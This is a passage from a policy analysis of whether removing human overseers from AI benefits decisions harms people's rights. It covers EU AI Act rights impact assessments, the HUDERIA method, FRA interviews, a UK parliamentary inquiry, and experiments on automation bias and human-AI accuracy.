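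Some losses are purely legal. If the agency rightly refuses a claimant but gives no reasons, she loses no money she was owed, and her case isn't counted as an error. She has still lost something that EU law protects, because the right to good administration includes a right to reasons. The same loss can also harm some claimants more than others. Four weeks without money is an inconvenience for a claimant with savings but may mean eviction for one without.

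Rights also limit the trade-offs an agency may make. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, small savings for thousands of taxpayers can outweigh a large loss to one person. European human rights law rules this out for a few rights, such as freedom from torture, which have no exceptions. Governments may limit most other rights, including privacy, but only where the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), notes that organisations can estimate the risk of a violation, but only courts can decide whether one has happened.

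### A fundamental rights impact assessment, step by step

A fundamental rights impact assessment is a structured review of how an AI system may affect people's legal rights. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires one from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must complete the assessment before first using a high-risk system of a kind listed in Annex III, update it when its information becomes outdated, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. A summary goes into a public database, except for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

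The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed this duty to December 2027, along with the other Annex III rules. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the assessments survived pressure to weaken or remove them. But organisations may cross-refer to their existing data protection assessments, and EDRi worries that they could use this as a shortcut and leave out all rights other than data protection.

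The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, offers a fuller method in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This guidance is not legally binding, and users can choose to adopt only parts of it. The steps below draw on Article 27, HUDERIA and a shorter outline by FRA. They use the example of an agency that wants its AI to decide benefits claims without a caseworker's approval.

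The agency starts by describing the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and how human oversight will work, as Article 27 requires. For this decision, the agency needs two descriptions, one with caseworkers' approval (the retained arm) and one with only an appeal afterwards (the removed arm).

Next it lists the people the system is likely to affect, including groups that could suffer more than others. HUDERIA suggests that assessors consult these people and consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. For example, an official who has never borrowed rent money from a relative may not think to test for problems with family loans.

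The agency then identifies the rights at stake. FRA recommends always checking three: privacy and data protection, equality and non-discrimination, and access to an effective remedy. The other rights to check depend on the setting. For example, a benefits decision also affects the right to social security and social assistance, and the right to good administration.

The agency estimates how severe each possible harm would be. HUDERIA divides severity into scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility (how far those people can be restored to their earlier position). Back-payment can make up for the loss of a month's benefit but cannot undo an eviction. HUDERIA also calls the proportion of a group that a system harms the "level of exposure". Its example of such a group is people of low socio-economic status when an AI model allocates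 public benefits.

HUDERIA accepts qualitative judgment as well as data for estimating the likelihood of harm, which is sensible for a system that nobody has used yet. An agency whose caseworkers already use the system can make a better estimate by having an independent assessor check the files where caseworkers overrode it.

The agency then plans its mitigation using HUDERIA's ranking of the options: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore the person's situation afterwards or, if nothing else is possible, compensate them. Under this ranking, replacing approval with appeal is worse even if the number of errors stays the same, because a caseworker who asks about the sister's loan prevents a wrongful refusal, while a successful appeal only restores the money later.

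Finally, the agency decides whether the remaining interference with rights is necessary and proportionate. In FRA's outline, the agency asks whether the interference is needed, and whether the benefits justify the risks, given other ways of reaching the same goal without AI. HUDERIA has a similar set of "zero questions", one of which concerns the marginal risk of adding AI to the existing process.

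Both of these compare using AI with not using it, and Article 27 requires a description of the oversight but not an estimate of what would happen without it. An agency can therefore complete a thorough assessment and still not know whether its caseworkers make the system safer. The simplest solution is to complete the assessment twice, once with oversight and once without, and compare the answers for each right.

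### Why severity times likelihood misleads

Many organisations rate severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. HUDERIA does not require this, but it allows risk matrices and semi-quantitative scores, and leaves the choice to the authorities or project teams.

These ratings are only ordinal, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose an assessor gives late payment a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 5, and eviction a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 2. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives both a score of 10. But if late payment costs a claimant the equivalent of one week's benefit and happens to 30% of claimants, while eviction costs the equivalent of 200 weeks' benefit and happens to 0.5%, the expected loss per claimant is 0.3 weeks' benefit from late payment and one week's benefit from eviction, more than three times as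 much.

The ranking can also depend on arbitrary labels. A harm with a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 4 scores 12, so it ranks above eviction. If the agency had numbered its severity levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the levels would be in the same order, but eviction would score 20 and rank first.

Subtracting one such score from another does not measure marginal risk. If removing the overseer raises a score from 9 to 12, the risk has not necessarily risen by a third. Multiplication also lets a low rating on one scale offset a high rating on another, so an irreversible harm to a few people can look minor. HUDERIA advises teams to consider both grave harms that affect few people and mild harms that affect many.

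Agencies should measure harm in natural units where they can, such as people refused, weeks without money or homes lost. Where they have only rough categories, following a rule is safer than multiplying scores for likelihood and severity. For example, an agency could have a senior official decide any case that risks serious and irreversible harm, however unlikely the harm seems.

### What organisations overlook

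FRA's study shows how far current practice is from these methods. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with providers of AI systems, ten with deployers (the organisations that use them), five with people whose organisations did both, and twelve with outside experts. The systems were for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public in interviews or small focus groups.

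None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks. One deployer of an asylum tool said respect for the rights to asylum, a fair trial and non-discrimination was one of the "unspoken premises" of the work.

In public benefits, five of the eight providers and deployers raised the risk of bias without prompting, and five raised privacy or data protection. Nobody named the right to social security and social assistance, which a wrongful refusal affects most directly, although one mentioned that people might lose income. Nobody in education named the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement named the presumption of innocence.

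These omissions affect what organisations measure. A welfare agency that thinks of rights mainly as data protection could report no data breaches in a year when it refused benefits to hundreds of eligible people.

Measures to reduce the risks were similarly patchy. Interviewees mentioned many, including anonymised data, bias tests and staff training, but in most cases FRA could not tell why they had chosen a measure or whether anyone had tested it. Many interviewees relied on human oversight. In a press release about the study, FRA (2025) described this as "not a blanket solution", because overseers may rely too much on the system's output or miss its mistakes.

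Even a formal audit can miss bias. One deployer of a system that assessed prisoners' risk of violence, self-harm and reoffending said that two audits had found no bias. An expert told FRA that the system appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores, while foreign prisoners received lower scores than nationals. An audit that compared only foreigners with nationals would not detect higher scores for Roma prisoners.

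FRA does not present its interview sample as representative, and the finding on law enforcement rests on one provider and two deployers. FRA guaranteed anonymity, so outsiders cannot examine the systems. An interviewee who does not mention a right may still protect it in practice. The interviews are good evidence that awareness is uneven, that organisations often lack proof that their safeguards work, and that many rely on human oversight without knowing whether it helps or hurts. They cannot show how often people suffer harm or what effect that oversight has.

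### Measures that an agency can collect

Six measures would tell an agency much of what it needs to know about a benefits system.

The first measure is wrongful denials per thousand decisions, which counts eligible people whom the agency refused. Many of them never complain, so an independent assessor has to check a random sample of refusals.

Error rates by group show which groups the mistakes affect most. For wrongful denials, the agency should divide by the number of eligible people in each group rather than by all applicants, because only eligible people can be wrongfully denied. It also needs data on who belongs to each group, which FRA's interviewees often lacked. One recruitment firm used nationality as a stand-in for ethnicity but admitted that it was a poor one. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that the 2026 amendments extended the legal basis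 for processing personal data to detect certain biases, but EDRi lists the handling of sensitive data among the areas where the amendments weakened or complicated safeguards. An agency should choose its measure before it sees the results because, as one deployer told FRA, "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories".

The agency can assess the duration and reversibility of harm together by recording how many weeks each person went without money and following up a sample to find out who lost a home, a job or access to credit.

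The other three measures are the share of refused people who appeal, the share of appeals that succeed, and the time to remedy, which should be counted from the refusal to the day the money arrives. An agency that counts from the day it registers an appeal leaves out the weeks the claimant spent working out what had gone wrong.

A hypothetical agency decides 10,000 claims a year, 9,000 from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority group in which families often lend each other money. Seventy per cent of each group is eligible. The agency compares a year in which decisions required caseworkers' approval with a year in which they did not.

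| | With caseworkers | Without caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong decisions | 400 | 340 |
| Wrongful awards | 183 | 144 |
| Wrongful denials | 217 | 196 |
| Wrongful denials per 1,000 decisions | 21.7 | 19.6 |
| Eligible majority claimants refused | 189 of 6,300 (3%) | 126 of 6,300 (2%) |
| Eligible minority claimants refused | 28 of 700 (4%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Refused people who appeal | 300 of 3,034 (10%) | 183 of 3,052 (6%) |
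| Appeals upheld | 90 of 300 (30%) | 55 of 183 (30%) |
| Typical time to remedy | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |

Removing the caseworkers reduces both wrongful awards and wrongful denials overall. But the AI misreads family loans, so wrongful denials among the minority rise from 28 to 70. Errors also take twice as long to remedy, because nobody has read the file before the appeal arrives.

Removing the caseworkers reduced wrongful denials from 217 in the first year to 196 in the second, but left more of them uncorrected. Appeals fell by more than a third, and the share upheld stayed at 30%. If every successful appeal corrects a wrongful denial, appeals corrected 90 wrongful denials in the first year and only 55 in the second. That left 127 eligible people without their money in the first year and 141 in the second. An agency might present the fall in appeals as a sign of satisfaction, and the steady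 share upheld might suggest that the quality of refusals had not changed, but neither figure measures how many wrongful denials went uncorrected.

### Three verdicts on the same figures

An agency that decides by total errors will remove its caseworkers, because there are 400 errors with them and 340 without them. Giving wrongful denials more weight than wrongful awards doesn't change the decision, since removing caseworkers reduces both.

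The verdict can change if the agency counts weeks of support. Suppose each award lasts a year. With caseworkers, eligible people miss 7,144 weeks: six for each of the 90 who win an appeal, and 52 for each of the 127 who never do. Without caseworkers, they miss 7,992 weeks, or 848 more, but the agency also makes 39 fewer wrongful awards, which saves 2,028 weeks of payments. If wrongly withholding a week's money is as bad as wrongly paying it, removing the caseworkers is still better. Keeping them is better if the agency considers wrongly withholding money more than about 2.4 times as bad. Both positions are defensible, so a total score depends on a moral judgment that the number alone doesn't show.

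With a minimum threshold for each right, a gain on one right cannot make up for a failure on another. Suppose the agency set three limits in advance: at most 25 wrongful denials per thousand decisions, at most 5% of eligible people refused in any group, and a typical time to remedy of at most eight weeks. The retained arm meets all three. The removed arm meets the first but fails the second, with a rate of 10%, and the third, with a wait of 12 weeks, so the agency must keep its caseworkers.

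Thresholds protect minorities well, but they have weaknesses. If the minority's rate had risen from 1% to 4.9%, the removed arm would still have passed the second test. If both arms fail, the thresholds do not show which is worse. Somebody also has to choose the limits, and an agency that sets its own can make them lenient.

A proportionality test starts with the agency's aim, which is to make fewer mistakes and free its staff for other work. Removing human approval serves that aim, so the next question is whether a less harmful measure would serve it about as well. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 files include money from a relative, and caseworkers check only those. If this brings wrongful denials in the minority back down to 28 and changes nothing else, total errors fall to 298, fewer than in either arm. The agency could also move some of the staff it no longer needs for the other 8,500 files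 to appeals, to shorten the wait. Full removal therefore fails the test, because the agency can get most of the benefit with much less harm. Keeping approval for every file also fails if saving staff time is a legitimate aim.

This is the best answer of the three, and only the proportionality test required anyone to look for it. The test still depends on the agency stating its aim honestly. If the agency defines its aim as "no caseworkers on routine claims", only full removal can achieve it. The rule for choosing files should also depend on their contents, as it does here. Sending every claim from the minority to a caseworker would treat people differently because of who they are, and might delay their payments.

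An agency could combine the methods, using thresholds to rule out unacceptable arrangements, a proportionality test to look for better ones, and a weighted total only to choose among those that remain.

### Harms that no single complainant carries

The measures above depend on identifying people whom the agency treated wrongly. But some harms are spread so thinly that nobody has a strong reason to complain, and others affect people who never deal with the system.

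Lost accountability is one of these harms. If no official decided a case, there may be nobody who can explain the decision or has to answer for it. In FRA's study, a deployer of a tool that finds security-related information in asylum hearings described the security authorities as "our black box". Staff send the authorities reports and hear nothing back, so they cannot learn whether the tool was right.

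An auditor can partly measure an agency's accountability by drawing 100 refusals at random and asking the agency to name the official responsible for each one and reconstruct the reasons within ten working days. The share of refusals for which the agency does both is a usable proxy, but it can mislead, because the agency may name an official who has no power to change anything or produce reasons it wrote after the event.

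Chilled speech is harder to observe, since it consists of things that people do not say. FRA's examples are prisoners who stop protesting peacefully because AI monitors them, and benefits applicants who express themselves less freely because AI will assess what they write. An agency can survey people about what they have avoided saying, or compare the number of complaints and claims in offices with and without the system. Surveys miss people who are too wary to answer. Complaints could fall because people are afraid, because they are satisfied, or because the complaints form is harder to find. Interviews can help distinguish these reasons, but cannot show how common each one is.

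Opinion polls are the obvious proxy for trust in institutions, but they are easy to misread. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey that FRA cites, 62% of some 26,400 Europeans thought that recent digital technologies, including AI, had a positive impact on social security benefits, and 22% thought the impact was negative. But the question covered everything from looking up information online to the automatic removal of benefits, and people may like the first and object to the second. Trust also changes slowly and for many reasons, such as a recession or an unrelated scandal. Nor is trust always good, because people may trust a system that is treating them badly.

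If an agency stops human approval in some regions before others, it can compare trust, complaints and take-up (the share of eligible people who claim) between them, which rules out some of these other explanations. Take-up is particularly useful because it also reflects people who have given up on the agency.

Several AI systems together can do harm that an assessment of any one of them would miss. HUDERIA advises teams to consider whether a system adds to wider damage when others serve a similar purpose. If a benefits office, a housing association and a bank all use AI that misreads family loans, the same woman could lose her income, tenancy and overdraft in one month, while each organisation would record only one error. Society as a whole losing control of AI would be a harm on a different scale, and assessing that possibility requires a different kind of argument.

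These proxies are too imprecise to convert into points and add to a count of errors. An agency should report them next to the error figures and state which changes would lead it to restore oversight.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

People can get a remedy only if they know that something went wrong and can show who was responsible. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined this problem in an inquiry that began in July 2025 and took more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee's report published on 14 September 2026, describes a "patchy and confused" legal landscape in which people harmed by AI may be unable to get redress.

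The committee, drawn from both Houses, heard about AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and about profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. It objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm.

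In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the announcement that accompanied its report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a dedicated AI Bill, a single independent regulator, bans on some uses of AI, prior approval for others that pose a high risk, and a duty to disclose when and how organisations use AI in ways that significantly affect people. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for automated decisions, and considers that having a "human in the loop" is not, alone, meaningful human involvement.

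According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026), the government had two months to reply to the 20 recommendations. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

A parliamentary inquiry can establish that a kind of harm occurs and that the law does not deal with it. Because witnesses volunteer or are invited, their evidence cannot show how common the harm is, or whether it is more common when nobody oversees the system. The finding on remedies is the most relevant to an organisation thinking of removing its overseers. If people already struggle to challenge decisions that involve AI, the organisation should show that its appeals work before relying on them in place of approval by overseers.

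### Is the lack of a human decision itself a harm?

So far, a decision without a human has counted as harmful only if it was wrong, slow, unexplained or hard to challenge. Some people think such a decision is harmful even when it is correct. EU data protection law lends this view some support by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

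One argument appeals to human dignity, which FRA explains as meaning, among other things, that nobody should treat people as objects. On this view, a machine that refuses a woman's claim because her file resembles other files has sorted her without considering her as a person. Some members of the public who spoke to FRA seemed to share this intuition. When discussing software that looks for false complaints to the police, one participant accepted that officers may be biased too, but still preferred dealing with a human.

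A second argument rests on the right to be heard. EU law requires public authorities to hear a person's side before deciding against them. A caseworker who sees an odd payment can ask about it and learn something that was not in the data. An appeal also gives the woman a hearing, but only after she has lost the money.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to have a human decide. Huq considers whether accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual judgment, or harmful effects on others could justify such a right, and concludes that none does in general. Much of the argument compares machines with real officials instead of ideal ones. Officials also generalise from past cases, and the reasons they write down may not be their actual reasons. Huq proposes a right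 that courts could enforce to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with built-in protections for due process, privacy and equality.

Those additional protections are essential because ordinary statistical calibration is not enough. A system is calibrated if, among people it gives a 90% chance of being eligible, about 90% are. Suppose it gives half the majority group a 90% chance and the other half 10%. It reads the minority's records less well, so it gives half of that group a 60% chance and the other half 40%. The system is calibrated for both groups, and half of each group is eligible. If the agency refuses everyone below 50%, it wrongly refuses 10% of eligible people in the majority and 40% in the minority.

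Counting the lack of a human decision as a harm can change the result of the comparison. In the invented example, removing human oversight prevents 60 errors in 10,000 decisions. If every claimant is harmed by having no human decide, and that harm is more than 0.6% as bad as an error, removing oversight does more harm than good. If only the 3,052 people whom the system refuses are harmed in this way, the threshold is about 2%. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the true value is above or below such small thresholds. An agency should therefore first calculate the result without this harm, then state openly whether it is adding anything for dignity and why.

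Huq's argument is strong against a right to a human decision in every case. Someone whose claim the system correctly grants within a minute has little to complain about. A caseworker who signs 200 refusals an hour does not respect the applicants' dignity, so removing that caseworker would not make their treatment less dignified.

It is weaker for refusals, where the right to be heard applies and often only the claimant knows the missing fact. A machine could partly meet this need by asking the woman about the payment and considering her answer before it decides. But it would still follow the rules it was given, whereas a caseworker can recognise that the rules did not foresee her situation and can be held accountable for the decision. An agency could therefore let the system grant claims alone but have a person hear the claimant before any refusal. In the example, caseworkers would then handle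 about 3,050 cases a year instead of 10,000. They would no longer catch wrongful awards, but the system makes fewer of those when it works alone.

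## Laboratory experiments on people who oversee AI

Much of the evidence about overseers comes from laboratory and online experiments, where researchers know the right answer to each case and can count mistakes. The most useful design has three conditions: people do a task alone, the AI does the same task alone, and people do it with the AI's answer in front of them. Without the AI-alone condition, an experiment can't show the effect of removing the overseer.

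### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers and extracted 370 measurements of the effect of combining people with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people or AI alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

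Hedges' g expresses a difference between two average scores in standard deviations, so that researchers can pool results measured in different units:

g = J × (average with human and AI − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that stops small samples from exaggerating the effect. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that people with AI scored about 2.3 points below the baseline. By convention, this is a small effect.

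The baseline for the −0.23 figure is the AI in some experiments and the human in others, so the figure doesn't estimate marginal risk. In experiments where the AI alone beat people alone, people with AI scored 0.54 below the AI, so removing the person would have improved performance. Where people alone beat the AI, people with AI scored 0.46 above people alone and even further above the AI, so removing the person would have made performance worse.

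In one research team's experiments, people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so removing the people would have raised accuracy by four percentage points. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, so removing the people would have lowered accuracy by 17 points. To improve on the AI by that much, participants must have corrected at least 63% of its errors on the bird photographs (17 divided by 27), and more if they also changed some of its correct answers to wrong ones.

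Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who cannot recognise a fake review has little basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject. If they reject answers at random, 73% of the answers they reject will be correct. This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

An organisation can use the pattern as a rough guide. If its caseworkers do worse than the AI when they work alone, it should be more doubtful that they will improve the AI's decisions. It still has to measure how well the caseworkers and the AI perform together, because results varied greatly between experiments and chance explains only about 2% of that variation. Vaccaro and colleagues add that even when the AI is more accurate on average, people may be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

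The average loss came from tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), as most overseers do. In tasks where people created something, such as writing, there was an average gain, but it could have been due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

All of these experiments predate today's models. AI now outperforms people at more tasks, so more forms of oversight probably resemble the experiments in which the person made the results worse.

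### Would overseers do better if they could learn?

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the same 74 papers to record what opportunities participants had to learn. A typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Participants saw the correct answer after each case, known as outcome feedback, in only 10 of the 74 papers.

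Human-AI combinations did worst when people saw the AI's explanations but received no feedback. They scored below the better of the human or AI alone, with a g of −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, g was 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help only when people can check them against results. Without that check, an explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing.

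This idea is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The favourable estimate comes from 24 of the 370 effects, and no study assigned feedback to some participants and not others. The studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked the moderators that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded and found the same pattern, but could not rule out unrecorded differences. On the other hand, most studies reported only an average over the whole session, which would hide any improvement towards the end.

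Feedback is also much harder to provide in an office than in an experiment, where a participant can learn the right answer within seconds. A caseworker who approves a wrongful refusal learns of it only if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later, and one who approves a wrongful award may never learn of it. An agency could give its caseworkers some feedback by having an assessor check a random sample of their files each week. If it has never done so, an experiment without feedback may fairly represent how its caseworkers perform now, but not how well they could perform with feedback.

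### Automation bias

Psychologists distinguish automation bias, where a person accepts an output unchecked, from complacency, a more general tendency to rely on the machine. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to how people divide their attention. A person with several things to watch looks less often at the one that rarely goes wrong.

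Researchers usually measure automation bias by deliberately including some wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a category suggested by an AI. Both beginners and experienced radiologists were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Wrong recommendations made them less accurate when accompanied by a short, easily understood explanation.

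The EDPS uses these experiments in a list of 12 assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed. Two assumptions about the technology are that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three about the overseers are that they know what to do, are able to do it, and intend to protect the people affected.

The other seven assumptions are about how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that automation does not influence human judgment, that a decision is not automated if someone supervises it, that overseers have the authority to decide, and that they have the tools to override the system. They also assume that people and machines perform better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system.

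The experiments so far support the EDPS's claims about influence, combination and explanations. They provide less evidence on authority and intentions, where the EDPS relies on real cases. In Poland, for example, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

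The list is useful for finding weak points in an oversight plan. It does not show that oversight usually fails, because the EDPS chose its examples to illustrate failures. Automation bias alone does not make an overseer add errors, since someone who accepts every output changes nothing. Overseers add errors through the opposite tendency, often called algorithm aversion, which leads them to reject correct outputs.

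### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on discrimination

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals prevent an AI from discriminating and found more aversion than bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

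The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each had five minutes to do sums, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

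Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, with a payment that depended on the chosen applicant's performance. The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide without AI, 474 to see the fair AI's recommendations and 477 to see the generic AI's. They told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI gave its strongest recommendation, professionals followed it only about 55% of the time, little more than chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account and compares the professionals' results with what the AI's recommendations would have earned.

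| | Points repaid on a loan of 100 | Sums done by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI's recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI's recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Professionals did no better than chance, and the AI's advice barely helped because they so often ignored it. By this measure, removing the professionals would have improved the results. But the table probably overstates the AI's performance, because the researchers tested it on the same 528 applicants they had trained it on, a limitation they acknowledge.

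The effects on discrimination were mixed. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured German applicants. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, professionals chose fewer women and fewer Italians. The conference paper describes this result as discrimination against women, but in the fuller report the reversal is clearest among male professionals.

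The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it does not show that overseers made discrimination worse, because its analysis of bias compares people with and without AI and has no comparison with the AI acting alone. The generic AI strongly favoured men, and alone it would have applied that preference to every pair. Professionals who often ignored it must have passed on only part of its bias. Removing them would probably have meant selecting better-performing applicants but discriminating more against women, so whether oversight helped overall depends on how much weight is given to performance and to discrimination.

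In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions were right.

### Experiments with language models

Recent experiments with language models let researchers estimate catch rates and wrongful overrides more directly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 physicians multiple-choice questions on skin disease. The physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then could revise their answers after seeing those of an AI that cites medical texts. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their errors and abandoned 23 correct answers.

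These figures measure the AI's effect on the physicians. The same counts also show the physicians' effect on the AI when all 736 final answers are sorted by whether the AI was right.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The AI alone was right on 87.5% of the answers. Physicians caught 31 of its 92 errors (34%) and ended with a wrong answer on 67 of the 644 that it got right, a wrongful override rate of about 10%. Removing the physicians would therefore have resulted in 36 fewer errors. At these rates, physicians would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time. They would still reduce total harm with this AI if each of its errors did more than 2.2 times as much harm as a wrongful override.

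Physicians were much less likely to catch the AI's errors when its citations seemed to support it. When the AI was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in 8 of 23 cases if at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so harder questions may account for part of the difference. But the result fits the antidepressant experiment, and it is a warning to organisations that add sources to an AI's output hoping to make errors easier to catch.

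Other medical experiments with language models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

Supervising an AI agent is harder in one respect, because the overseer has to check a piece of work instead of choosing between answers. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the coding-agent experiment mentioned earlier, in which 36 people each had six programming tasks to complete. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that an automatic check caught in two, and contained an error that the check missed in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

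Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors for which there was a usable result. The rate ranged from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, and varied even more by task, from 8% to 75%. In 79% of the misses where participants rated their confidence in the code, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and under six where they missed it, so time spent was a better sign of effective oversight than confidence.

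Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had performed. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. This is what Berger and colleagues would predict, but every participant got this feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

The alertness that follows an obvious error may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but an overseer in an office may go through hundreds of correct outputs between errors.

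### What the laboratory leaves out

Errors are far more common in most of these experiments than in a system that an organisation would want to leave unsupervised, which makes oversight look more valuable. The coding agent made a mistake in four of six tasks, and the physicians' AI was wrong about one time in eight. When errors are rare, people tend to miss more of them but raise fewer false alarms. If the AI improved, the physicians would therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors than 34% and raise false alarms less often than 10% of the time, but the experiment cannot show which rate would fall faster.

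A few studies use more realistic error rates. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which an AI gave pathologists 5,264 predictions, of which 120 (2.3%) were wrong. In 12 cases, a pathologist did worse by adopting a wrong prediction. When an AI errs this rarely, even an experiment with thousands of readings yields few cases from which to estimate how often people catch its errors.

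Experiments also test a narrow form of oversight. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which resembles approval. Participants could not have the AI switched off after spotting a repeated fault, so the results leave out the later errors that an overseer would prevent by doing so. The results are therefore little help to an agency deciding whether to stop monitoring or end its quarterly reviews.

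The person in an experiment usually has the same information as the AI. The Joint Research Centre arranged this to make the comparison fair, but professionals it interviewed said their advantage lay in assessing a candidate's particular situation. A participant looking at a fixed list of characteristics cannot ask questions as a caseworker can, so such an experiment can underestimate how many errors a good overseer would catch.

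Real overseers also have more at stake. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned about €4 to €6 on average from their choices, and a bad choice could not damage their careers. A real overseer may be afraid to override a system that later turns out to have been right, or to approve a decision that ends up in court. The first fear would lead overseers to catch fewer of the system's mistakes and wrongly override it less often, while the second could have the opposite effect. It is hard to predict which fear would be stronger in a particular office.

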